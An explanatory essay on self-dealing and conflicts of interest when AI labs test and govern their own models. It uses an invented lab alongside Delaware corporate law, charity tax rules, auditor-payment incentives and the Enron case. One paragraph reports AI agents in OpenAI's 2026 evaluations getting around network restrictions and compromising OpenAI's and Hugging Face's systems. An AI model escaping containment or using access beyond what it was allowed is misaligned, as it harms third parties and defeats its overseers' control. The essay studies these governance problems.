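# Self-dealing risks when AI labs evaluate and govern their own affiliated entities

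## What is self-dealing, and how can it arise inside an AI lab?

Self-dealing is using a position of trust to benefit oneself or an entity in which one has an interest. The textbook case is a trustee who sells her own land to the trust she manages. She acts for both the buyer and the seller, so the trust's beneficiaries have to rely on her to set a fair price. The same problem can arise at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The people who run a lab's business may also oversee its safety, own companies it buys from, or choose and pay the outsiders who test its models.

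The company that will earn money from a new model also largely decides whether it is safe to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. Developers pursue capability, speed and market position, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

### The terms

A conflict of interest arises when a personal interest or another duty may sway how a person carries out a duty. The most careful account of the idea comes from medicine. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies committee divides a conflict into a primary interest (such as a patient's welfare or honest research), a secondary interest (such as money, promotion or a favour to a friend), and circumstances that create a risk that the secondary interest will have undue influence. Most secondary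 interests are respectable. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee does not think money necessarily corrupts more than ambition does.

Directors and officers have a legal duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the organisation's interests, or a charity's mission, ahead of their own.

A related party is a person or entity that can influence an organisation's dealings through control, office, ownership or family. The International Accounting Standards Board's *IAS 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2026) includes anyone who controls or significantly influences a company, its key managers, their close family, and entities that such people control. The rule covers transfers between related parties even when nobody charges for them, so it applies to a gift of computing time as well as a sale.

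"Affiliate" is a narrower term than "related party". Two entities are affiliates when one controls the other or a third party controls both. *Who Is An Affiliate And Why Does It Matter* (Securities Law Blog, 2023) quotes the US securities law definition, which also covers control through intermediaries. Control can be hard to identify, and one US federal rule, *§ 1508.905 Affiliate* (eCFR), lists interlocking management or ownership among the signs of it. A lab's subsidiary is therefore both an affiliate and a related party, while a supplier that the lab's chief executive partly owns may be only a related party.

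Auditors distinguish two forms of independence. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2024), defines independence of mind as the state of mind that lets someone reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider, weighing the visible facts, would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. An honest tester who owns shares in the lab she tests may have an independent mind, but she doesn't look independent, and readers of her report can't check her state of mind. A tester with no shares or contract may look independent but be too fond of old colleagues at the lab to write a harsh report.

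Companies also describe some board members as independent, meaning they have no tie to management or the company that would sway their decisions, though definitions differ on which ties count.

### Three roles in a release decision

Releasing a model requires three roles. The commercial entity builds the model and gains from its release. The evaluator, who may be on the lab's staff or from outside, tests the model and supplies the evidence. The safety body can say no and delay the release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction, between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They argue that no structure connects these powers today, and that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

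Two documents, both written by the lab, link the roles. A safety framework is the lab's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A system card, published with a model, reports the model's capabilities, risks and test results.

Labs' safety frameworks leave them considerable discretion. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks and gave none more than 49% for risk governance, which includes how a company makes go/no-go decisions and who can challenge management. The lowest score was 7%.

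Some labs have also chosen legal forms that are unusual for startups, where investors ordinarily take board seats to protect their money. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the company's board, so that people with a mission rather than a shareholding have final authority. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) attribute the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic to concerns about AI safety, and question whether these structures achieve what their founders intended.

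### Four routes to a conflict

Pellworth is an invented lab, a public benefit corporation worth $100 billion. A nonprofit, the Pellworth Foundation, appoints its board and owns a quarter of its shares, and the Foundation's safety committee can hold back any model. An outside firm called Tarn tests the models. Pellworth plans to release a new one in March, a month before a rival's. Tarn has found that the model sometimes helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure when it should refuse, and the result is very near the threshold in Pellworth's safety framework. The committee could allow the release now or wait three months for more tests.

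**Shared directors.** Suppose five of the Foundation's seven directors also sit on the company's board. On Monday they approve a company budget that assumes a March release, and on Thursday, acting for the Foundation, they consider whether to delay the model. They owe duties to both bodies and are unlikely to set aside Monday's vote, so they have a conflict even if none of them owns shares. How far this applies to OpenAI, where the two boards overlap heavily, is discussed later. Overlap also has a benefit, since directors who know the business are harder for managers to fool.

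Accounting rules may not cover shared directors. Under the Australian text of IAS 24, issued by the standards board AASB, two entities are not related parties simply because they have a director in common. A supplier whose only tie to Pellworth was a shared director would not be a related party, but Pellworth and its Foundation would be, because one controls the other.

**Personal stakes in trading partners.** Pellworth rents computing capacity from a data-centre company, Ostrey, for $440 million a year. A fair price would be $400 million. Pellworth's chief executive owns 2% of Pellworth and 20% of Ostrey, so the $40 million overpayment costs him $0.8 million through his Pellworth stake and brings him $8 million through his Ostrey stake, a net gain of $7.2 million before tax. Anyone who owns a larger fraction of the seller than of the buyer gains when the buyer overpays.

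The price might be fair. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures* (2009) calls related-party relationships "a normal feature of commerce and business". But related parties may agree to terms that strangers would refuse. The relationship can also change what a company does even when the two parties make no deal. The IASB gives the example of a subsidiary that drops a trading partner after its parent buys a firm in the same line of work as that partner. Similarly, Pellworth might never ask a cheaper data centre for a quote. If Ostrey earns more when more people use Pellworth's models, the chief executive's stake also gives him a second reason to want the model released in March.

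**An overseer whose wealth depends on the company.** The chair of the safety committee was an early employee and still holds Pellworth shares worth $30 million. If a three-month delay would take 5% off the share price, voting to wait costs her $1.5 million. The Foundation has the same conflict of interest on a larger scale, because its quarter of the company would lose $1.25 billion that it had meant to spend on charity. The charitable purpose makes this conflict more sympathetic, but funding charity is still a secondary interest when the question is whether the model is safe.

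Shareholders have some reason to be good overseers, since a catastrophe would cost the chair far more than 5%. But her shares only make her careful about harm that eventually lowers the share price, and a good deal of harm might never do so.

**An evaluator that depends on the lab.** Tarn earns 60% of its income from Pellworth. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need repeat business from labs have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Refusing the money would only partly free Tarn from this pressure, because it would still need access to the model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a lab opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the lab controls the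 terms either way.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluators as those who are free of undue influence from both the developer and whoever provides the infrastructure for the tests, and who can repeat the tests and keep working over time. They draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. The prospect of a job can create similar pressure. A tester at Tarn who hopes to join Pellworth next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, and that incentive won't appear on any invoice.

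### Conflict, misconduct and self-review

None of the people at Pellworth has done anything wrong so far. The National Academies committee insists that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone, so finding one is a judgement about the situation, not the person in it. For the same reason, the committee dislikes the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, which suggests that a conflict becomes real only when somebody acts on it.

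When people accused of a conflict say their motives are good, as they often do, the committee replies that outsiders can seldom establish motives reliably, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Asking to be judged on the decision itself is a better answer, but many of the people affected lack the knowledge to judge it, and experts may only be able to do so after the damage. Many decisions are also close calls. The chair of Pellworth's committee might vote for March because Tarn's evidence truly persuades her that the risk is small. Someone with no shares might vote the same way, and outsiders couldn't tell the two votes apart.

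Self-dealing goes beyond a conflict of interest because it involves a decision. Whether it also requires a bad motive depends on the definition. The dictionary entry in FindLaw's *Self-Dealing* covers transactions "intended primarily" to benefit oneself or a narrow group of insiders. California's rule for charities, which Nonprofit Law Blog quotes in *California Nonprofit Law*, does not mention intention. It depends on whether a director has a material financial interest in the transaction and whether one of the listed exceptions applies. A well-meaning director could therefore break the California rule and still fall outside the dictionary's definition. Both definitions also refer to transactions, and a vote to release a model is not obviously one. Pellworth's chair could make herself richer without the Foundation signing a contract, so the law of insider deals may be of limited help.

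Factors other than money can also bias judgement. The IESBA code separates a self-interest threat, where a financial or other interest may sway the accountant, from a self-review threat, where the accountant may not properly evaluate earlier work, whether her own or a colleague's, on which she now relies. Imagine that Pellworth's head of safety has a fixed salary and no shares. She designed the training meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, and now she advises the committee on whether it worked. She has no shares to sell, so someone else has to evaluate the work. An outside evaluator can end up in the same position if it recommends a fix and later returns to grade it.

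The code also lists familiarity and intimidation. Familiarity arises when a long relationship makes an accountant too accepting of a client's work, and intimidation when pressure deters her from acting objectively. Both seem relevant to embedded evaluators, which are outside organizations whose staff work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and people.

A whole lab can be in the same position as that head of safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the labs' voluntary commitments as self-referential in every part, because each lab defines safety for itself, evaluates itself against that definition and interprets the results.

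### Why AI makes the problem harder

Conflicts of interest are everywhere in business, and most industries muddle through. Two features of AI make muddling through less comfortable.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Brundage and colleagues accept that labs have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise. But what the public sees rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues add that the labs largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what gets released and how people interpret it. Removing the insiders would not fix this. Much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations sits in the private sector, as Thurnherr and colleagues note, and an outsider with no ties to a lab often has too little access to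 assess the risk, while the lab has full access but a stake in the result.

Self-dealing at an AI lab may also harm people who are neither shareholders nor customers. When a chief executive overpays a supplier he owns, the losers are mostly the other shareholders, who can at least sell their shares, vote or sue. Customers who dislike a product can stop using it. These options are of little use to a stranger harmed by a badly tested model.

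Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Charnock and colleagues attribute the incident to weaknesses in monitoring and containment, which are distinct from a conflict of interest. The incident is still relevant to self-dealing because Hugging Face was harmed by tests it had no part in, and OpenAI held most of the evidence afterwards. Two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated on site for six days but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

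## How does the law test deals between insiders and organisations they control?

The chief executive of Pellworth, the invented lab, gained when Pellworth overpaid Ostrey for computing. In general, if an insider owns a share *a* of the buyer and a share *b* of the seller, and the buyer overpays by *x* dollars, her stake in the seller gains *bx* and her stake in the buyer loses *ax*. Her net gain is (*b* − *a*)*x*.

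Suppose Pellworth also signs a ten-year contract to buy a million megawatt-hours of electricity a year from a power company called Kestrel Ridge at $70 a megawatt-hour. Other generators would charge $60, so Pellworth overpays by $10 million a year, or $100 million over the contract. Ines Harrow, a Pellworth director, owns 1% of Pellworth and 30% of Kestrel Ridge. The first row below uses her actual stakes, and the others change her stake in Pellworth.

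| Share of Pellworth (*a*) | Share of Kestrel Ridge (*b*) | Harrow's gain from a $100 million overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | $29 million |
| 0% | 30% | $30 million |
| 30% | 30% | nothing |
| 40% | 30% | a loss of $10 million |

If Harrow owned 40% of Pellworth, she would want the price to be too low, at the expense of Kestrel Ridge's other owners. She has no stake in Pellworth, so she bears none of the cost if it overpays. The same is true of every charity director when the charity overpays, because nobody owns a charity.

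The formula only helps someone who knows the fair price. Pellworth can get other quotes for electricity because there is a market for it, but a made-to-order data centre may have no close comparison. The price alone would then give a judge little evidence of whether the deal was fair, so courts also examine how the two sides agreed on that price.

### Entire fairness

OpenAI's and Anthropic's for-profit companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have long described the duty of loyalty in strict terms. In *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*, Moore (1983), writing for the state's Supreme Court, repeated a 1939 demand that there be "no conflict between duty and self-interest". Taken literally, that would rule out Harrow's contract at any price. In practice, the courts allow such deals but scrutinise some more closely than others.

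The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) describes the most lenient and the strictest standards of review. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors were faithful to their duties. Under entire fairness, the defendants must prove that both the price and the process were fair. The choice of standard matters because entire-fairness cases often survive an early motion to dismiss, and the defendants then face the expense of further litigation and perhaps a trial.

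In *Weinberger*, the Signal Companies owned 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company, and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's data to conclude that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. Signal offered $21, at which it expected a return of 15.7%. Paying $24 would have lowered the expected return to 15.5% and given UOP's other shareholders more than $17 million extra.

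UOP's outside directors never saw the study. They approved the merger within four business days, relying partly on a hurried opinion letter from an investment bank. A banker had brought the letter to the meeting with the price left blank. A majority of the minority shareholders then voted for the deal, but Moore called the vote "meaningless" because nobody had told them about the $24.

Moore divided fairness into fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers the timing of a deal, who started it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what they disclosed, and how they won approval. Fair price covers the economics, including assets, earnings and future prospects. Judges weigh the two together, though price may matter most where there is no fraud. The court found Signal's dealing unfair but sent the question of whether $21 was too low back to the trial court.

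The price in Harrow's contract would look bad next to the $60 quotes. To decide whether the dealing was fair, a judge would ask who suggested Kestrel Ridge, whether anyone sought other bids, and whether Harrow withheld what she knew about its costs. But a court would not ordinarily apply the full test to a deal with one director out of seven if she disclosed her interest and the others approved the deal. Courts have mostly reserved the strictest review for controllers, who can pick the directors they negotiate with.

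A charity can also be a controller. Suppose the Pellworth Foundation, which owns a quarter of Pellworth's shares, also owned all of Kestrel Ridge. It would gain (1 − 0.25) × $100 million, or $75 million, and Pellworth's other shareholders would lose the same amount.

### From two safeguards to one

The *Rutledge* opinion traces how courts responded as companies' lawyers looked for ways to make controllers' deals safer. One device was a committee of independent directors that could negotiate and refuse a deal, and another was a vote by shareholders with no tie to the controller. Decisions in 1985 and 1994 held that either device would shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but the court would still examine fairness. Under a 2014 decision known as MFW, the court would apply the more lenient business judgment rule if a controller made a buyout conditional on both devices from the start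 and both worked properly.

In *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) extended MFW from buyouts to any deal in which a controller stands on both sides and receives something the other shareholders do not. He also held that every member of the committee had to be independent. One of the three members had been the controller's chief financial officer, and the committee chose him to take its counteroffer to the controller's chief executive.

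A year later the legislature reversed much of this. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), usually known by its bill number, SB 21, rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation law. Shareholders can no longer win damages or a court order for breach of fiduciary duty over a controller's deal if any one of these conditions holds:

1. A committee of at least two directors, all of whom the board has judged disinterested, knows the material facts and has the power to negotiate and reject the deal. A majority of its disinterested members approve in good faith and without gross negligence.
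2. The deal depends on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes cast approve it. The vote must be informed and free of coercion.
3. The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

Only a transaction that takes the company private still needs both the committee and the vote, unless the defendants can show that it was fair. For deals with ordinary directors such as Harrow, the disinterested members of the full board can approve them, and a committee is necessary only if most of the board has a conflict.

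Five of Pellworth's seven directors, including Harrow, also sit on the Foundation's board. If Harrow owns the stake in Kestrel Ridge, she can disclose it and leave the room, and four votes from the other six directors will protect the contract. If the Foundation is the seller, the five shared directors are probably too close to it, but the remaining two can form a committee and approve the deal. The Foundation appointed both, but under the new section 144 that alone is not evidence against their independence.

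In both versions, the $10 a megawatt-hour can become legally irrelevant once the right people have approved the contract knowing the material facts. A shareholder then has to challenge their good faith, care or independence. Directors might be grossly negligent if they never asked for another quote, but probably not if they asked and then made a poor choice.

The amendments also make independence harder to challenge at listed companies. If a board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts must presume that the director is disinterested unless a plaintiff brings "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) was the first judge to interpret the provision, in *Ayers v. Foley*. Two committees at Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had approved a $50 million share grant to its founder and chairman. Will dismissed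 the claims over the grant because the shareholder had not pleaded enough to overcome the presumption for three directors whose independence he questioned. She let a claim over the directors' own pay go forward because the people who approved it were paying themselves, but she did not hold that the pay was unfair.

### The dispute over SB 21

*Rutledge* began with a deal much like the Kestrel Ridge contract. Clearway Energy bought an asset tied to an Idaho wind project from its own majority shareholder. The price rose from $107 million to $117 million by closing. A committee approved the purchase, and the public shareholders never voted on it. Thomas Rutledge, one of those shareholders, alleged that Clearway had overpaid. He also argued that SB 21 was unconstitutional because it stripped the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, of its power to grant remedies and applied to deals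 already done.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear claims like Rutledge's, and that the legislature may change the rules that court applies, as it did when it let companies shield directors from damages for carelessness. They also found that Rutledge had no property right in the old standard of review. They did not decide whether Clearway had paid too much, and did not need to decide whether SB 21 was good policy.

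The policy case for clear safe harbours rests on cost and predictability. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, argue that boards had to plan around hundreds of decisions that left judges wide discretion, and that clear safe harbours will reduce litigation. They are lawyers at Skadden, a corporate law firm, so this is partly a view from the defendants' side, but some of their points are hard to dismiss. They note that a vote requiring a majority of all outstanding minority shares can fail because of low turnout. In the UOP merger, 92% of the minority votes cast were in favour, but these were only 51.9% of the minority's shares. The merger needed only a majority of the minority shares voted. If it had needed a majority of all minority shares, a slightly lower turnout could have defeated it.

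Delaware also had a commercial motive. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many saw SB 21 as an effort to win back companies considering leaving the state after recent court decisions. Fidelity National did leave, moving its legal home to Nevada the day after the *Ayers* suit arrived. A state that competes for companies has a reason to please the people who choose where to incorporate, and those people are often the insiders these rules restrain.

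Law professors filed briefs on both sides of *Rutledge*, with a group of Corporate Law Academics (2025) supporting the challenge. The old case law contains a good argument for keeping both a committee and a shareholder vote, which is that each can catch the other's failures. A committee can bargain, which scattered shareholders cannot do, and a shareholder vote checks a committee that may be too friendly with the controller.

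The bigger worry may be that insiders withhold information. Even honest outside directors could approve a poor deal at UOP, because nobody had shown them the study. The UOP merger would also lose its protection under SB 21, since approval counts only when the committee or the shareholders know the material facts, but someone would first have to find the study. SB 21 also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records before suing, mostly to formal items such as minutes, board materials and directors' independence questionnaires. A study that insiders kept from the board is unlikely to be among them. Micheletti and colleagues explain that to get emails and similar records, a shareholder must now show a "compelling need" by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard to do without knowing what the emails contain.

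The amendments' practical effect is still partly uncertain. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025) says they will probably need further interpretation. Section 144 still lets people ask for court orders against deals that broke the company's charter or the required procedures, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if plaintiffs must first post an expensive bond.

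### What companies must disclose

Public companies must also tell investors about insider deals. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, covers transactions in which a related person has a material interest, if they exceed a threshold the SEC set at $120,000 in 2006. Related persons include directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the company's stock, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, explain the interest, and give the approximate value of the transaction and of that person's share in it. It must also describe its procedures for approving such deals.

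If Pellworth were listed, it would have to report a $700 million contract in which Harrow's interest was about $210 million. Item 404 would not require it to report the $60 quotes. Investors would learn that a conflict existed and how large the contract was, but would have to work out for themselves whether the price was fair.

Item 404 also leaves out some deals that would benefit an insider. A person's interest generally doesn't count as material if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, a shareholding there, or both, provided that all the related persons together hold less than 10%. If Harrow owned 9% of Kestrel Ridge and had no other role there, she would still gain (0.09 − 0.01) × $100 million, or $8 million, by the formula, but Pellworth would not have to disclose the deal under Item 404.

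US accounting standards, like the international standard IAS 24, also require companies' financial statements to describe material related-party transactions and the amounts involved. A company may claim that a deal was on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unrelated parties would agree to, only if it can substantiate the claim. Private companies may prepare accounts to these standards without publishing them, and Item 404 does not apply to them until they register with the SEC. When a company files to sell shares to the public, it must disclose roughly three years of such deals at once.

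In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, Shleifer, Djankov and colleagues (2008) asked law firms in 72 countries how the rules in force in 2003 would treat one invented deal. A Mr James owns 60% of the buyer and 90% of the seller, and the buyer pays too much for the seller's trucks, so he gains 30 cents on each dollar of overpayment. The researchers scored each country on what the parties had to disclose, who had to approve the deal, and how easily shareholders could sue. Countries with higher scores tended to have more developed stock markets, and common-law countries tended to score higher than civil-law ones. Criminal penalties and fines, which the researchers measured separately, showed no comparable relationship with market development.

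A summary in NBER's *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* recommends combining full disclosure of large deals with "approval by disinterested shareholders". SB 21 makes that approval optional for most controllers' deals, so the research counts somewhat against the statute, though the evidence is only suggestive.

The scores describe the law on paper in a single year. Countries with good self-dealing rules may also have better courts, and a large stock market may create demand for strict rules instead of resulting from them. The study measured the size and health of markets, not how many bad deals the rules prevented.

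### Charities

Charities face stricter rules, which makes sense because their insiders lose no money of their own when the charity overpays, and there are no shareholders to object. US tax law presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, for example by being a church, a school, a hospital, or an organisation that draws enough of its support from the public. Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code governs self-dealing at private foundations, and section 4958 governs it at public charities. States add their own rules, such as section 5233 of California's Corporations Code.

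| Rule | Whom it covers | What it targets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4941 | Private foundations and their insiders | Most sales, leases and loans between them, even at a fair price | The insider owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year, then 200% if the deal stands uncorrected |
| Section 4958 | Public charities and their insiders | Any benefit to an insider worth more than the charity receives in return | The insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, then 200% if the excess stays uncorrected |
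| Section 5233 | Charities incorporated in California | Deals in which a director has a material financial interest, with listed exceptions | A court can make the director hand back profits or property |

Suppose the Foundation had bought the power instead of Pellworth. Both federal rules treat a company as an insider if insiders own more than 35% of it. If Harrow held 40% of Kestrel Ridge, section 4941 would forbid a private foundation to sign the contract even at $60. A public charity could sign at $60, but at $70 section 4958 would tax the excess. The charity's price would be presumed reasonable if board members without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on comparable prices and recorded their reasons. Harrow actually holds 30%, so Kestrel Ridge would not automatically count as an insider, though the tax authorities could still argue that the overpayment indirectly benefited her.

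Section 5233 has no such ownership threshold. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the usual route requires the charity to show that it acted for its own benefit, that the terms were fair, and that a majority of the directors in office approved in good faith, without counting the interested director's vote. It must also show either that it could not have got a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or that the board concluded this after a reasonable investigation. A $60 quote would probably make the contract fail this test. California requires both approval and fairness, while Delaware's section 144 accepts either.

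However, the buyer in this example is Pellworth, a company that the Foundation controls. Section 5233 applies when the charity itself is a party to the transaction, so it probably doesn't cover this contract. Section 4958 can cover benefits provided through an entity the charity controls, but Treasury regulations define control of a stock company as owning more than half of it by vote or value. The Foundation owns only a quarter by value, so whether section 4958 applies may depend on whether the power to appoint the board counts as a majority of the vote. Charity law therefore may not govern a company's deals even when its parent is a nonprofit.

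The federal categories also affect whether such a parent can exist. A private foundation and its insiders together generally may not hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock, so a foundation like Pellworth's has a strong reason to qualify as a public charity. It would then face the looser federal rule on self-dealing.

State attorneys general protect the public's interest in charitable assets. They can investigate charities, sue directors who misuse funds and object to major transactions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

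### Fair deals and unsafe decisions

Suppose Pellworth negotiates the price down to $60 per megawatt-hour, which is fair by any standard, and Harrow's colleagues approve the contract with full knowledge of her stake. The contract starts in March and obliges Pellworth to pay whether or not it uses the power. If Pellworth delays its new model by three months and cannot resell the electricity, it will pay $15 million for 250,000 megawatt-hours it doesn't need. The contract therefore gives everyone at Pellworth another reason to release the model on time, and none of the tests above would count this against the contract.

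These rules are even further from covering the release decision. Section 144 defines a director's material interest as a benefit "other than one which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". A director with $30 million in Pellworth shares might vote against delaying the model. If the shares rise, every shareholder gains in proportion, so the shares alone would not give her a material interest. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, owning stock likewise does not by itself create a conflict when a director balances profit against the public benefit. This is sensible as company law, because owning shares aligns directors' interests with those of the investors they serve, but the people at risk from an unsafe model may own no shares.

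Delaware law's closest equivalent to a safety test is the duty of oversight, which courts treat as part of the duty of loyalty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to proceed after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. A lab's directors could face a similar claim if they had no system for hearing about dangerous test results. Directors who received the results, discussed them and made a bad decision would usually avoid liability, because judges ask whether directors tried to oversee the risk, not whether they assessed it correctly.

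### Who may sue

A claim over the Kestrel Ridge contract belongs first to Pellworth, whose board decides whether to bring it. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile, as Will explains, if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Fidelity National had eleven directors, and the shareholder who sued conceded that five were independent of the chairman. He therefore had to disqualify all of the other six, but he failed to do so.

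Suing over a public benefit corporation's mission is harder still. Plaintiffs who claim that the directors failed to balance profit with the public benefit must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Pellworth, which is worth $100 billion, that means $2 billion of stock. If Pellworth were listed, $2 million of stock would be enough. Customers and members of the public cannot bring such a claim, even though the stated benefit may be for them.

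The attorney general can sue over a self-dealing transaction at a California charity, as can the charity itself, a director, an officer, a member acting on the charity's behalf, or anyone the attorney general authorizes. The Internal Revenue Service collects the federal taxes on self-dealing, and the SEC enforces Item 404. Someone injured by Pellworth's model would have to bring an ordinary injury claim and show that Pellworth was legally responsible for the harm, regardless of what Pellworth had paid for electricity.

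## What happens when inspectors are chosen and paid by those they inspect?

The rules on insider deals mostly don't apply to the release of a model, so a lot depends on what its testers report. Tarn, the outside firm that tests Pellworth's models, gets most of its income from Pellworth. Financial auditors and pollution inspectors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have learned a fair amount about how the payments affect their reports.

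### When a false pass pays

Suppose Tarn finds a serious problem in a Pellworth model. It can report the problem, or it can issue a false pass, which is a report that the model met the standard when it did not. Which option pays better depends on four quantities:

- *F* is the profit Tarn expects from future work for Pellworth.
- *q* is the amount by which reporting bad news raises the chance of losing that work.
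- *p* is the chance that somebody catches a false pass.
- *L* is what Tarn would then lose, through fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients.

Reporting the problem costs Tarn *qF* on average, and a false pass costs it *pL*. Tarn therefore loses less money by giving a false pass when *qF* is greater than *pL*.

Suppose Tarn expects $12 million of future profit from Pellworth. A bad report would raise its chance of losing the work from 10% to 40%, so *q* is 30% and reporting honestly has an expected cost of $3.6 million. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being caught and Tarn would then lose $40 million, the expected cost of lying is $2 million. Tarn would be $1.6 million better off, on average, by lying. The table shows how four reforms would change this calculation.

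| Reform | Variable it changes | *qF* | *pL* | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Tarn may not sell Pellworth other services | *F* falls to $5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| Somebody other than Pellworth's managers picks the evaluator | *q* falls to 5% | $0.6 million | $2 million | No |
| A second team rechecks some of Tarn's results | *p* rises to 20% | $3.6 million | $8 million | No |
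| The penalty doubles | *L* rises to $80 million | $3.6 million | $4 million | No |

With other numbers, it might take several reforms at once. If nobody ever checks, *p* is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter anyone. If Pellworth has no influence over Tarn's future work, *q* is zero, and Tarn gains nothing from a false pass unless Pellworth bribes it.

Tarn might well still be honest, since the inequality only describes a temptation. It also treats Tarn as a single person. The bonus of the employee who signs the report may depend on Pellworth's business, while the firm bears most of the loss, so she can gain from a false pass even when Tarn doesn't.

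### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept billions of dollars of activity off its books, partly through deals with LJM, a group of investment funds that its chief financial officer ran. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron's accounts.

*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, including about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on the deals of LJM and another off-the-books entity, and then audited the results. Besides being paid by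 Enron, Andersen was therefore checking its own work, which the accountants' ethics code calls a self-review threat.

In February 2001, Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen estimated that the fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that it could manage the risks. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work, and other partners could presumably see what had happened to him.

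Enron's directors did little to offset this pressure. None of the audit committee members whom Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. A senator asked Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the committee for more than ten years, whether he had ever known auditors to admit they were too close to management. He said he had not, and that auditors who did "would not last very long", which in the model's terms means he thought *q* was close to one.

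Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002) reports the firm's defence that Enron failed because of risky business decisions and that Andersen had communicated fully with the audit committee. But Enron's directors told the Senate staff that Andersen had never passed on its concerns. The subcommittee accepted that the directors had not known everything but thought they had ignored more than a dozen warning signs.

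According to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, Andersen gave up its US accounting licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* reports that 28,000 people lost their jobs. The conviction was for obstruction of justice, over the destruction of documents, so even before it was overturned, it did not establish that Enron's fees had led to a lenient audit.

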